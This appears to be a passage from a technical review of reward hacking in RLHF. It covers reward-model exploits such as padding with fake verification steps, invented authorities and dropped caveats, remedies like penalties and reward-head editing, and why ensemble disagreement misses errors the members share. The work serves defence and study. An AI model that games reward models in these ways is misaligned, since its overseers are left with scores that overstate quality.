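It is less clear why this penalty should prevent extreme scores. In Hong and colleagues' formula, the push on each score depends on the batch average and is the same for every response, so scores of 50 and −50 cancel out and add no penalty. Their text instead describes the push as proportional to each response's own score. The penalty may work by discouraging the model from scoring both responses to a prompt very high or both very low, since a random batch often won't contain scores that cancel them. The activity did vary less in size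 with the penalty than without it.

The results are good but modest. Judged against a gold reward model, the penalised reward models ranked responses best on unseen prompts and on responses from unseen language models. A policy trained on one of them kept improving by the gold score, while a policy trained on an ordinary reward model stalled halfway through training. On RM-Bench, a test that includes pairs of responses with subtle differences, the strongest penalty raised accuracy on hard pairs from 47.8% to 55.7% but lowered it on easy pairs from 88.4% to 81.9%, leaving overall accuracy at 70%. Hong and colleagues care more about the hard pairs because earlier work found that accuracy on them correlates best with policy quality. In a final test with larger reward models and a milder penalty, the policy's win rate rose from 8.41% to 9.02%, and its responses were 39% shorter.

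The benefit may depend on the model. *BaseReward* (2025) tested a similar penalty on a reward model for images and text, and its developers left the penalty out of their standard training.

#### Editing the reward head

*HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) needs examples of known exploits but no further training. The researchers first built RewardHackBench, a benchmark of 1,203 pairs of good and flawed answers covering 13 kinds of exploit. For 784 pairs on law, policy and compliance, two attorneys prepared the questions and good answers, and GPT-5-mini rewrote each answer to introduce one flaw while keeping the length the same. The flaws include fake authorities, missing steps in the reasoning and missing caveats. The other 419 pairs came from an existing test.

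Eight open reward models preferred the good answer in 67.5% to 84.1% of pairs on average, but five of them fell below 50% on at least one kind of exploit. One model with three billion parameters preferred the good answer only 21% of the time when the flawed answer had its caveats removed. Larger models didn't always do better. The largest, with 20 billion parameters, averaged 79.9%, while one with three billion averaged 82.8%.

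HARVE, their remedy, changes only the reward head w, which turns the last layer's activity h into a score by the formula r = w · h:

1. Find pairs in which the reward model prefers the flawed answer.
2. For each kind of exploit, average the difference in h between the flawed and good answers. This gives a direction in the space of possible activity.
3. Subtract the part of w that lies along these directions, multiplied by a strength α.

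Suppose h has two numbers, one for substance and one for confident tone, and w = (3, 2). A good answer with h = (2, 1) scores 8, and a flawed one with h = (1, 4) scores 11. If the exploit direction is pure tone, an edit with α = 1 changes w to (3, 0). The good answer then scores 6 and the flawed one scores 3.

Liu and colleagues chose strengths from 1.1 to 2.5 for real models, so the edit did more than remove the feature. With α = 1.5, the example's head becomes (3, −1), which penalises a confident tone even in a good answer.

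For each model, they targeted the three or four professional kinds of exploit on which it did worst. The per-model results show average accuracy on those kinds rising from 62% to 86%, compared with about 70% after fine-tuning on the same examples. (The paper's text gives a gain of 21 points, not 24.) On all other kinds of exploit, the average gain was only about one point, and three of the eight models got slightly worse.

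That contrast supports the objection to training on discovered exploits, even though HARVE does no training. Liu and colleagues report gains on RM-Bench, which covers other domains, but they used RM-Bench scores when choosing α, so it isn't an independent test. They didn't train any policies on the edited reward models.

### What can an archive of failures certify?

A developer might respond by collecting many different exploits, sorting them into types and fixing every type. Shihab and Afrin (2026), in *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models*, worked out what such an archive can guarantee. They start with correct solutions to maths problems and search for edits that make the answer wrong but raise the score. An exploit's severity is the amount by which it raises the score. The search divides edits into 25 cells (five kinds of edit at five sizes) and keeps the most severe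 exploit in each cell.

Suppose a developer repairs a fraction ρ of the cells and can prove that severity in those cells is now at most ε. If no other cell has a severity above U after the repair, then

$$\text{average severity} \le \rho\,\varepsilon + (1-\rho)\,U$$

With 24 of 25 cells repaired to a severity of 0.02 and the last one at 0.9, the average severity is at most 0.96 × 0.02 + 0.04 × 0.9 ≈ 0.055, and at most 4% of cells are worse than 0.02. But the worst exploit still has a severity of 0.9, and training rewards the policy for finding it.

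Shihab and Afrin prove that the fraction of cells repaired cannot by itself guarantee anything about the worst case. They illustrate this with an artificial grid of 576 cells, where every severity is known and the highest is 1. Repairing 82% of the cells left a worst-case severity of 0.95, and repairing 96% left 0.62. Even with only one cell unrepaired, it was 0.15.

Calling a cell "repaired" is a strong claim, because failing to find an exploit does not show that none exists. The grid also covers only the kinds of edit its designers thought of.

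A worst-case guarantee requires knowing how far any possible exploit can be from one that the developer has checked. If severity changes by at most L per unit of distance, every possible exploit lies within distance d of a checked one, and the checked ones have severity at most ε, then

$$\text{worst severity} \le \varepsilon + L\,d$$

Shihab and Afrin applied the formula to a real process reward model from Qwen, using ε = 0.02, L = 0.46 and d = 1, with distance measured between cells. This gives a bound of 0.48, compared with 0.294 for the worst exploit they had found. The bound stayed at 0.48 with 20 of the 25 cells checked and dropped to 0.02 only with all 25. Even the 0.02 figure isn't a certificate, because they estimated L from the exploits they found and two edits in the same cell can be very different texts. Nobody seems to have a measure of distance between texts that would make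 the bound both valid and useful.

#### Repairing a real model

Most of the exploits in the Qwen model came from padding. When a solution's score is the average of its step scores, high-scoring filler raises it. For example, adding four confident "verification" steps that score 0.9 to four steps that average 0.6 raises the score to 0.75, even if the final answer is now wrong. The search found 44 such exploits when it used the average and only one when it used the lowest step score, which extra steps can't raise. But the policy that wrote only a stock opening sentence exploited the lowest score in a different way.

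Shihab and Afrin then fine-tuned the Qwen model on 20 exploits from 53 problems and ran a new search for exploits on 54 other problems. The search found exploits for 8 of the 54 before fine-tuning and for 2 to 4 afterwards, depending on the training run. The highest severity fell from 0.333 to between 0.177 and 0.212, which is still more than half its original value. The model became better at ranking correct solutions above wrong ones, but its probabilities became less accurate.

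The archive's variety made no difference to the repair. Fine-tuning on randomly chosen attacks, or only on the strongest ones, left exploits for 2 of the 54 problems, while further training on clean data alone had no effect. But all 20 exploits from the archive were the same kind, padding with false verification, so the experiment couldn't show whether repairing one kind of exploit protects against another.

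## How can you test whether a reward ensemble's uncertainty is calibrated?

Retraining on known exploits can leave others in place, so developers would like a warning when a score may be wrong. They could then send doubtful cases to human reviewers or withhold reward for them. Disagreement between an ensemble's members is supposed to provide this warning. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) points out that disagreement helps only if the variance in the members' scores reflects the ensemble's actual lack of knowledge, so developers have to check this before relying on it.

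Testing a reward ensemble's uncertainty requires checking whether its average prediction is calibrated and whether the disagreement among its members is informative. The average is calibrated if, for example, the responses it favours with 80% confidence win 80% of the time. The disagreement is informative if the members differ most on the comparisons that the average gets wrong. An ensemble can have either property without the other, but studies often report only one.

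### Calibration of the average

The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error, or ECE. Sort the comparisons into bins by confidence, meaning the predicted probability of the favoured response. In each bin, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy, then average the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{n_m}{n}\,\left|\text{accuracy}_m - \text{confidence}_m\right|$$

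Here is an invented ensemble with 100 comparisons in three bins:

| Comparisons | Average confidence | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 55% | 50% | 0.05 |
| 30 | 75% | 70% | 0.05 |
| 30 | 95% | 80% | 0.15 |

The ECE is 0.4 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.15 = 0.08. The ensemble is overconfident, especially where its confidence is highest.

Now take an ensemble of two members that give the favoured response probabilities of 60% and 80% in every comparison. The average is always 70% and the disagreement never changes. People's actual preferences do vary:

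| Comparisons | Ensemble average | People who prefer the favoured response | Error of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 70% | 70% | 0 |
| 25 | 70% | 100% | 30 points |
| 25 | 70% | 40% | 30 points |

The favoured response wins 35 + 25 + 10 = 70 of the 100 comparisons, exactly as predicted, so the ECE is zero. Yet the members disagree just as much where their average is right as where it is 30 points off. If both members instead gave 70% in the last 50 comparisons, the ECE would still be zero, but their disagreement would be misleading, because it would be highest where the average is right.

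Park, Greenewald and colleagues (2025) warn in *Know What You Don't Know* that binned measures have a related weakness, since they can give a good score to a model that always predicts the overall average. It is harder to get a good Brier score this way. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 or 0). In the example it is 0.21, whereas a model that predicted the right rate for each group would get 0.165. But the Brier score also uses only the ensemble's average prediction, so it can't show whether the disagreement between members is informative.

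### Putting the members on one scale

Comparisons don't fix a reward model's zero point, so the spread of an ensemble's raw scores can be misleading. In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025) trained ten reward models on the same data with the same settings, and the models gave widely different scores to one correct answer about who created Superman. Different zero points may account for some of that spread.

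Subtracting each member's overall mean removes a constant offset, but the Bradley–Terry formula also allows a different offset for every prompt. Suppose two members score two responses to each of two prompts:

| | Prompt 1, first response | Prompt 1, second response | Prompt 2, first response | Prompt 2, second response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | 2 | 1 | 5 | 4 |
| Member 2 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 1 |

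Both members have a mean of 3 and the same standard deviation, so adjusting their overall mean and scale would leave their scores as far apart as before. They differ by 3 on every response, yet they make identical predictions about both comparisons. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) states more generally that global calibration doesn't remove a member's prompt-specific offsets. Subtracting each member's mean for the prompt removes them, so every score becomes 0.5 or −0.5 and the disagreement vanishes.

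Differences in scale are harder to deal with. If one member scores two responses 2 and 1 and another scores them 4 and 2, centring leaves ±0.5 and ±1. Some of that difference is real disagreement, because the first member predicts a 73% chance that people will prefer the first response and the second predicts 88%. But members that started from different networks may also have scores in different units, and then it makes sense to divide each member's scores by their standard deviation on a fixed set of responses.

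Measuring the variance of the predicted probabilities instead of the scores avoids both problems, because offsets cancel within each pair and every probability lies between 0 and 1. But the logistic curve is flat at the ends, so the same disagreement about the score gap between two responses produces much less variance when the gap is large. Two members that put the gap at 0 and 1 predict 50% and 73%, while two that put it at 4 and 5 predict 98.2% and 99.3%. Variance measured this way will therefore be low wherever the average prediction is confident, and confident predictions are usually right anyway. A fair test should measure whether disagreement predicts errors better than the average prediction's confidence does.

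### Ways to test disagreement

Researchers have used four main tests:

- Correlation with error. Rank comparisons by disagreement and by the size of the ensemble's error, and see how well the rankings match.
- Coverage. Use the disagreement to put upper and lower bounds on each prediction, and check how often the truth falls outside them.
- Active learning. Choose which comparisons to label by their disagreement. If disagreement marks gaps in knowledge, the reward model should improve faster than with random choices.
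- Drift. Train a policy on the reward model and check whether disagreement rises as the policy's responses become less like the training data.

The correlation test requires either many votes on each comparison or a synthetic ground truth. If 70% of people prefer a response, a correct prediction of 70% will still look wrong when the vote comes from someone in the other 30%. With only one vote, researchers can't tell this noise from a real error.

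### A negative result from 2022

*Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (Gleave and Irving, 2022) reports what is still one of the most thorough tests, part of which used a synthetic truth. About 93,000 human comparisons of Reddit post summaries were available for training, and 2,284 human comparisons of news summaries were used as unfamiliar test data.

Gleave and Irving built each ensemble from copies of the same pretrained language model, using models with 117 million to 1.3 billion parameters. They gave each copy a new, randomly initialised last layer and then trained the whole network. They trained each copy on its own random half of the comparisons, with double weight on each comparison.

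The ensemble's average predictions were well calibrated, including on the news summaries, and calibration improved with model size and more data, so a developer who checked only calibration would have found no problem.

The active learning test went badly. At each step the method looked at 16 random comparisons and chose one to label, up to a total of 4,096. Gleave and Irving tried three rules for choosing:

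- Take the comparison whose predicted probability is closest to 50%.
- Take the one on which the members disagree most.
- Pick a member at random and take the comparison that it scores highest.

None of the selection rules did significantly better than choosing comparisons at random. The 50% rule may have failed because it tends to select comparisons on which people are split, so the labels are mostly noise. Selecting by ensemble disagreement didn't help either, although it should avoid this problem because more data would reduce the disagreement.

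Active learning could also fail because all the comparisons were about equally useful, in which case the uncertainty estimates wouldn't be to blame. So Gleave and Irving tested the estimates directly:

1. Train a reward model, the oracle, on all the human comparisons.
2. Sample new labels from the oracle's predicted probabilities.
3. Train an ensemble on a subset of the data with these labels.
4. For each test comparison, measure the ensemble's error as the KL divergence between its prediction and the oracle's.
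5. Compute the rank correlation between this error and the variance of the members' predictions.

A rank correlation of 1 would mean that more disagreement always went with more error, and 0 would mean no relationship. The correlation was 0.25 with three members and 0.36 with 42 members, the best result in the study. Disagreement therefore explained at most 13% of the variation in error (0.36 squared).

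A small example shows how little a correlation of that size guarantees. Put five comparisons in order from least to most disagreement, and suppose their errors rank 1, 5, 2, 3 and 4, where 5 is the largest. The differences between the two rankings are 0, 3, 1, 1 and 1, so

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \times (0 + 9 + 1 + 1 + 1)}{5 \times (25 - 1)} = 0.4$$

That's higher than anything Gleave and Irving found, but the worst error falls on the comparison with the second-lowest disagreement. A policy that exploits overrated responses would benefit most from large errors with low disagreement.

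The oracle is also a reward model, so these errors measure how far predictions are from another network's outputs, not from human judgments. The study also covers only one task, and because it chooses from existing summaries, it may understate how much active learning could help with newly written ones. Gleave and Irving count that choosing clips by disagreement helped on about three quarters of the robotics and Atari tasks in earlier work by Christiano and colleagues.

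### Is shared pretraining the reason?

Gleave and Irving suspect that the ensemble members were too similar because they all came from one pretrained model. Fine-tuning works with relatively few comparisons because the network stays close to what it already learned, but this also limits how much the members can differ. They suggest pretraining several smaller models separately and speculate that thousands of fine-tuned members might also be enough, but they tested neither idea.

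Newer evidence supports the first half of this explanation. Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, trained small language models that shared the first part of their training and then saw the remaining data in different orders. They compared the disagreement between these models with that between models trained separately from the start. If the models share the first b of T units of training, the fraction of the disagreement that sharing removes is roughly

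$$0.857 \left(\frac{b}{T}\right)^{0.445}$$

Sharing half of training removes 0.857 × 0.5^0.445 ≈ 63% of the disagreement, and sharing 90% removes about 82%. The formula must break down as sharing approaches 100%, because models that share all their training are identical and have no disagreement left, yet it gives a reduction of only 86%. Training only LoRA adapters, which are small additions to a frozen network, reduced disagreement by a further factor of two to four compared with continuing to train the whole network.

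These models predict the next token and don't judge responses. Fine-tuning on preferences gives a network a new task and a new last layer, which may create some disagreement. The experiment also measures how much disagreement remains after sharing, and even a small amount could still occur where the ensemble is wrong. So the experiment makes the explanation more plausible but doesn't show that separate pretraining would raise the correlation above 0.36.

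Formenti, Agrawal and Garg (2026), in *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?*, are more optimistic about disagreement. They trained two language models against each other. The first writes a response meant to keep disagreement low within an ensemble of preference models. The second reads that response and writes an alternative meant to make the ensemble disagree about which is better. On new prompts, this training increased the share of comparisons in which disagreement was high and the ensemble preferred the response that a synthetic oracle ranked lower.

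So a search for disagreement can turn up real errors. But the training may produce more high-disagreement comparisons of both kinds, right and wrong, so this increase doesn't show how well disagreement separates right from wrong. Formenti and colleagues call the link between disagreement and error heuristic, since ensemble members may agree on a wrong preference. Their practice of leaving near-ties out of the count of serious errors is worth copying, because reversing the order of a near-tie does little harm.

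### Bounds instead of a single number

The coverage test appears in *RewardUQ*, which compares four ways to attach uncertainty to a reward model:

| Method | Source of the uncertainty |
|---|---|
| Small heads | 20 small networks that read the output of one frozen language model |
| Adapters | 8 sets of LoRA adapters, each with its own final layer |
| Dropout | 20 random maskings of the last layer's activity in a model trained directly on preferences |
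| Bayesian head | A formula for the uncertainty in the weights of a single final layer |

The Bayesian head needs only one network. Its uncertainty is high when a response's internal features point in a direction that the training comparisons barely covered.

Each method produces a score r and an uncertainty u, and the bounds on the score are r ± βu. Suppose two responses score 2 and 1, with u = 0.3 for both and β = 2. Their intervals are 1.4 to 2.6 and 0.4 to 1.6. The gap between the scores could plausibly be as small as 1.4 − 1.6 = −0.2 or as large as 2.6 − 0.4 = 2.2, so the chance that people prefer the first response lies between 45% and 90%.

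The comparison's measure for bounds, the expected bound calibration error, groups the upper bounds into bins and averages how far the observed preference rate exceeds the bound in each bin, weighted by bin size. If a bin's average upper bound is 90%, the bin's error is 0.05 when people preferred those responses 95% of the time and zero when they preferred them 80% of the time. Lower bounds need no separate check, because an upper bound for one response gives a lower bound for the other.

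Bounds of 0% and 100% on everything would pass this test perfectly and be useless. *RewardUQ* therefore also counts a prediction as confident when the two score intervals don't overlap, and combines accuracy and confidence in a ranking score:

$$\frac{\text{confident and right}}{\text{right} + 0.2 \times \text{wrong}} - \frac{\text{confident and wrong}}{\text{wrong} + 0.2 \times \text{right}}$$

Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 comparisons right. If it is confident about 40 of the right ones and 5 of the wrong ones, it scores 40/84 − 5/36 ≈ 0.34. If it is confident about 40 of the right ones and 10 of the wrong ones, half of each, its confidence doesn't help predict its errors, but it still scores 0.20. The score deliberately rewards accuracy as well, so a good ranking doesn't prove that the uncertainty is informative. Changing the constant in the formula from 0.2 to 0 would give the uninformative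 model a score of zero.

The researchers trained on three preference datasets and tested on RewardBench, with starting models of 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. The ECE was typically below 0.1 for every method. The bound error was below 0.01 for the two models examined closely and usually below 0.04 across all runs, but it rose sharply for the small heads on the largest model. These figures are low partly because the researchers chose settings that kept both errors under a limit on validation data.

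The Bayesian head had the highest ranking score in most settings but did worse than the small heads when both were trained on UltraFeedback. The starting model mattered more than the method. The small heads and the Bayesian head, which leave the language model frozen, did much better on a network already trained as a reward model on 26 million comparisons than on a general language model. On the general model, they did worse than the adapters and dropout, which change more of the network. Most earlier studies started from general models, which may explain some of their poor results.

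Larger models brought diminishing improvements in the ranking score, which the researchers attribute to overconfidence. They deliberately did not test the methods during policy training, to keep the quality of the uncertainty separate from the complications of reinforcement learning. That makes the comparison cleaner, but it doesn't show how the four methods would perform on responses that a policy had optimised.

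### What happens to calibration on unfamiliar inputs

Even a modest change of input can upset calibration. LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023), in *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, took a single reward model trained on English summaries and had the texts machine-translated into French, Spanish and German. They translated the prompts (the posts to be summarised), the responses (the summaries) or both:

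| Prompts | Responses | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 72.3% | 0.145 |
| Translated | English | 70.3% | 0.108 |
| English | Translated | 65.7% | 0.200 |
| Translated | Translated | 64.4% | 0.198 |

Translating the responses did much more damage than translating the prompts, lowering accuracy by almost 7 points. If the calibration errors are all overconfidence, average confidence equals accuracy plus ECE, so it fell only from about 87% for English to 86% with translated responses.

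Translating only the prompts improved calibration but lowered accuracy. On the same assumption, confidence fell to 81%, and because the model had been overconfident before the translation, this brought its confidence closer to its accuracy. A lower ECE on shifted data therefore doesn't mean that a reward model performs well under the shift.

LeVine and colleagues saw the same effect more strongly when they inserted, deleted or replaced words at random. With a few changes to the responses, accuracy fell faster than confidence and the ECE rose. With many changes, confidence fell too, and calibration became better than on the original text. That isn't evidence of a useful model, because predicting 50% for two strings of random words is perfectly calibrated but uninformative. It's also unclear whether the original labels still apply to text that garbled. The translated summaries behaved like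 text with about 15% of its words changed, so the main risk of overconfidence is on text that is only slightly unfamiliar.

They also tried to detect unfamiliar text from the scores, using a formula that flags pairs in which both responses score low. It rated a pair with a translated response as less familiar than an ordinary English pair 73% of the time. This needs only one model, but flagging unfamiliar text doesn't reliably identify errors, since the model still judged about two thirds of the translated summaries correctly.

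Because the study used a single reward model, it can't show how disagreement changes under a shift. In another field, *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (2026) tested ensembles that predict what will happen in an environment. The rank correlation between disagreement and error was 0.68 for behaviour like that in the training data, but 0.03 for random behaviour. If reward ensembles behave similarly, a correlation measured on familiar comparisons would not show how well disagreement predicts error on unfamiliar ones, where developers need it most.

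### Does uncertainty rise as a policy drifts?

Policy training also produces unfamiliar responses. In *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles*, Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2024) measured how much ensemble members disagreed at increasing KL divergence from the starting policy. Their ensembles each had five sets of LoRA adapters on a shared network. Like Gleave and Irving, they worried that the members would be too similar, so they trained a second ensemble with an extra loss term that encourages the adapters' weight matrices to point in different directions.

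Disagreement within the plain ensemble rose quickly as KL divergence increased from 0 to 50. That made it hard to distinguish good responses from those of overoptimised policies, which had a KL divergence of roughly 50 to 100. Disagreement within the diverse ensemble rose gradually throughout. Zhai and colleagues take this as evidence that the diverse ensemble detects unfamiliar responses better.

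Rising disagreement is a weak test of calibration, even though the gradual curve looks more useful. Anyone training a policy can already compute its KL divergence, and a signal that only tracked KL divergence would produce a perfect curve. A better test is to compare responses at the same KL divergence and check whether those with more disagreement are also the ones that the reward model overrates.

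Training ensemble members to differ can also make them disagree simply because each member has become worse. When Ravanbakhsh and colleagues penalized similarity between their language models, the models disagreed more, but each also predicted text less well, which largely cancelled the benefit to the ensemble. Zhai and colleagues' results show no sign of this problem. Their diverse ensemble was as accurate as the plain one on summaries (69.7%) and slightly more accurate on conversations (72.0% against 71.0%).

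Their published calibration errors, between 0.48 and 0.52, are not comparable with those of other studies. They rescaled the scores so that the largest gap in the test set corresponded to 99% confidence, so the confidence for every other pair depends on one extreme pair. They also binned pairs by the difference between the scores of the preferred and rejected responses. If that difference keeps its sign, as the formula suggests, nearly every bin contains only right or only wrong predictions, with an accuracy of 100% or 0%. A well-calibrated model that often predicted probabilities near 50% would then get an error near 0.5.

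An ensemble takes less compute if its members share almost all of one network. In *Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation*, Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) put three final layers, or heads, on one network and used the lowest of the three scores as the reward. They checked the calibration of both the mean and the minimum score. The minimum was technically miscalibrated, because when its confidence was high, its predictions were correct more often than that confidence implied. They regard this underconfidence as useful caution.

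Ahmed and colleagues attribute the weak link between disagreement and error in Gleave and Irving's 2022 study to its narrow task, summarisation, and expect a stronger link on varied instructions. They describe the earlier ensemble as a shared network with separate heads, but its members were fully fine-tuned copies, which had more room to differ than three heads do. The task could still be part of the explanation. Testing that would require measuring how disagreement between the heads relates to error on varied instructions, which a calibration curve for the mean or the minimum doesn't do.

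### Process reward models, where the truth can be counted

Calibration is easier to test in a process reward model for mathematics because its score can represent a measurable probability that a partial solution will end in a correct answer. Park and colleagues estimated this probability by having a language model finish each partial solution many times and counting the correct answers. They compared the estimates with the scores of a seven-billion-parameter Qwen process reward model on the familiar MATH500 problems and harder ones from the 2024 and 2025 AIME contests.

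The scores were too optimistic, above all for weak solvers and hard problems. Some optimism is unavoidable, since the chance of success depends on which model finishes the solution, and the reward model doesn't receive that information. Park and colleagues retrained its final layer for each solver on solutions to 500 other problems:

| Model finishing the solutions | Problems | ECE before | ECE after |
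|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | MATH500 | 0.110 | 0.086 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | AIME | 0.508 | 0.069 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | MATH500 | 0.279 | 0.094 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | AIME | 0.236 | 0.004 |

The last figure is weak evidence of good calibration, because this small Llama model solves only 0.4% of the AIME problems on a single attempt, and predicting a chance near zero every time would give an almost perfect ECE. A variant of ECE that weights every bin equally was still 0.131, which suggests that the rarer, more confident predictions remained poorly calibrated.

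The retrained layer predicts the median success rate and several other quantiles. For the 10% quantile, the loss penalizes an overestimate nine times as much as an underestimate of the same size, so training lowers the prediction until the true rate falls below it only one time in ten. You can test coverage directly by checking whether the true rate falls below the predicted quantile about 10% of the time.

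Calibration doesn't matter for best-of-n itself, which depends only on the order of the scores. It matters when the probability drives a decision, such as how many solutions to sample. To have a 99% chance of at least one correct solution when each attempt succeeds with probability p, one needs

$$n = \frac{\log(1 - 0.99)}{\log(1 - p)}$$

attempts. If p is 0.5, seven are enough. If the reward model predicts 0.5 but the true value is 0.1, those seven attempts succeed only 52% of the time, and the right number would have been 44.

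Park and colleagues saw this effect. With the original scores, their rule allowed about one attempt per problem, out of a possible 64. The small Llama model solved 22.8% of MATH500 this way, compared with 47.6% using all 64 attempts. With the recalibrated lower quantile, it solved 46.2% with 64% as many attempts.

### A test protocol

None of these studies tests an ensemble on everything it would face in use, but together they suggest how to do it. A developer would measure calibration and disagreement on four sets of responses:

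| Responses | Why they belong in the test |
|---|---|
| Held-out comparisons | They give a baseline that should look good |
| Shifted comparisons, such as new tasks, languages or styles | Confidence may stay high as accuracy falls |
| Best-of-n winners, for example at n = 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 | Selection concentrates the errors that the ensemble misses |
| Outputs of a trained policy, at several points in training | The policy can produce errors that sampling would never find |

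The best-of-n set is needed because ensemble disagreement can work as a warning on random responses but fail on selected ones. Suppose 1% of responses are badly overrated and disagreement is high on 90% of those. That's an excellent detector on random samples, but one response in a thousand is still badly overrated with low disagreement. Best-of-n with a large n will probably draw one of these and may well choose it. Raising n in steps shows where the warning starts to fail.

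On each set, the developer would compute the accuracy, ECE and Brier score of the average prediction, and how often the truth falls outside the bounds. To test the disagreement, the developer would centre each member's scores by prompt and then compute the main figure, the rank correlation between disagreement and error. The developer should compare this with the same correlation for simpler signals, such as the average's own confidence and, for a trained policy, the KL divergence. It also helps to count the serious errors among the comparisons with the least disagreement, leaving out near-ties.

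Each test needs labels from outside the ensemble because, as *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* shows, the members' scores alone can't reveal an error they all share. For mathematics, the labels can come from answer keys or repeated attempts. For other tasks, they have to come from people, or from a gold reward model whose pretraining and data differ from the ensemble's, with people checking a sample of its judgements.

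The number of comparisons people have time to label limits how finely calibration can be measured. With 100 labelled comparisons in a bin, the uncertainty in its accuracy is about ±10 percentage points. Ten bins on each of the four sets therefore require 4,000 labels, and testing several values of n separately requires more. If fewer labels are available, it makes sense to use fewer bins and collect most of the labels for the best-of-n winners and the policy's outputs, because existing datasets already include labels for ordinary held-out comparisons. A developer who plans to penalise uncertain scores during training should also take the policy's outputs from a policy trained with that penalty, since this training rewards the policy for finding errors on which the ensemble members agree.

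## Which errors does ensemble disagreement miss?

Disagreement can reveal only the mistakes that an ensemble's members don't share. If five reward models all overrate a long answer by 2 points, their disagreement is zero and their average is 2 points too high. How often this happens depends on how strongly the members' errors correlate, which also determines how much averaging helps.

### How much error averaging removes

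Suppose an ensemble has J members. Member j's error on a response, $e_j$, is its score minus the response's true quality, after subtracting the member's offset for that prompt. The errors have mean zero and variance σ², and the average correlation between two members' errors is ρ. To find the variance of the average error $\bar e$, square the sum of the errors and divide by J². The square contains J terms that average σ² and J(J−1) cross terms that average ρσ², so

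$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar e) = \frac{J\sigma^2 + J(J-1)\rho\sigma^2}{J^2} = \sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{J} + \rho\,\frac{J-1}{J}\right)$$

With five members and σ² = 1, the variance is 0.2 if the errors are uncorrelated and 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.68 if ρ = 0.6. Since independent models would have a variance of σ² divided by their number, the ensemble is worth

$$J_{\text{eff}} = \frac{J}{1 + (J-1)\rho} = \frac{5}{3.4} \approx 1.5$$

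independent models.

Adding members barely helps. At ρ = 0.6, ten members bring the variance down to 0.64 and a hundred to 0.604, but it can't fall below ρσ² = 0.6 however many are added. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) derives the same plateau for accuracy. By its formula, models that are each right 84% of the time, with normal errors correlated at 0.6, can't together be right more than about 90% of the time, however many there are. Changing how the outputs are combined doesn't remove the floor either. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) finds that when agents' errors are positively correlated, every rule that uses only their votes keeps some error, however large the committee.

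### What disagreement measures

Take disagreement to be the variance of the members' scores for one response. The true quality is the same for every member, so it cancels when one subtracts the mean score, and only the errors remain. For each response,

$$\frac{1}{J}\sum_j e_j^2 = \bar e^{\,2} + \frac{1}{J}\sum_j (e_j - \bar e)^2$$

The last term is the disagreement. Averaged over responses, the left side is σ² and the first term on the right is the variance of the average error. The expected disagreement is the rest:

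$$\sigma^2 - \mathrm{Var}(\bar e) = \sigma^2(1-\rho)\,\frac{J-1}{J}$$

For five members with σ² = 1:

| Correlation ρ | Variance of the average error | Expected disagreement | Worth in independent models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 5.0 |
| 0.3 | 0.44 | 0.56 | 2.3 |
| 0.6 | 0.68 | 0.32 | 1.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.92 | 0.08 | 1.1 |

As ensemble members share more of their errors, they disagree less and the ensemble becomes less accurate. A developer choosing between two ensembles with equally accurate members would therefore get the larger error by picking the one whose members agree more.

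Disagreement could still identify the worst responses within one ensemble, but the formulas don't guarantee it. If the errors are normally distributed and every pair of members is equally correlated, the disagreement on a response is statistically independent of the average error on it, so disagreement doesn't help predict that error. It becomes informative when harder responses produce larger shared and individual errors. That may be why Gleave and Irving found a correlation between disagreement and error that was positive but never above 0.36.

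### Why the scores alone can't reveal a shared error

Suppose three reward models score a legal answer that cites an invented precedent at 2.9, 3.0 and 3.1. Their disagreement is the same whether the answer's true quality is 3 and they are almost exactly right, or its true quality is 0 and they all overrate it by about 3.

Afrin and Shihab, in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove this in general. Write member j's score as $q + b_j + e_j$, where q is the quality and $b_j$ is the member's offset for the prompt. Now take any function h of the response that averages zero over the responses to that prompt, add it to the quality, and subtract it from every member's error:

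$$(q + h) + b_j + (e_j - h) = q + b_j + e_j$$

Every score stays the same even though the shared error differs, so a developer cannot tell from the scores alone whether that error is large or absent. To do so, the developer needs either outside evidence about quality or an assumption about how the errors arise.

Watching a policy train doesn't show whether the answers its verifier accepts are correct. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) compares two hypothetical training runs that use the same verifier (a system that accepts or rejects answers) and the same random choices. In one run, every accepted answer is correct, and in the other, some are hacks. The responses, rewards and policy updates are identical because the training procedure doesn't use correctness. A person who reads the answers can tell the runs apart only by using outside knowledge of what is correct.

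### How much can best-of-n exploit?

A shared error does most damage when something selects for it. Afrin and Shihab bound the damage for best-of-n. If v is the variance of the average error, then the response with the highest ensemble score satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{score} - \text{quality}] \le \bar b + \sqrt{2v\log n}$$

where $\bar b$ is the average offset for the prompt, which raises all the scores equally and so doesn't affect the choice. The expected loss of quality, compared with choosing the best of the n responses, is at most twice the square root.

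With n = 100, v = 1 and no offset, the bound on overstatement is 3.03 for a single model, 2.50 for five models with ρ = 0.6, and 1.36 for five independent models. The bound for the independent models reaches 2.50 only at about six million samples.

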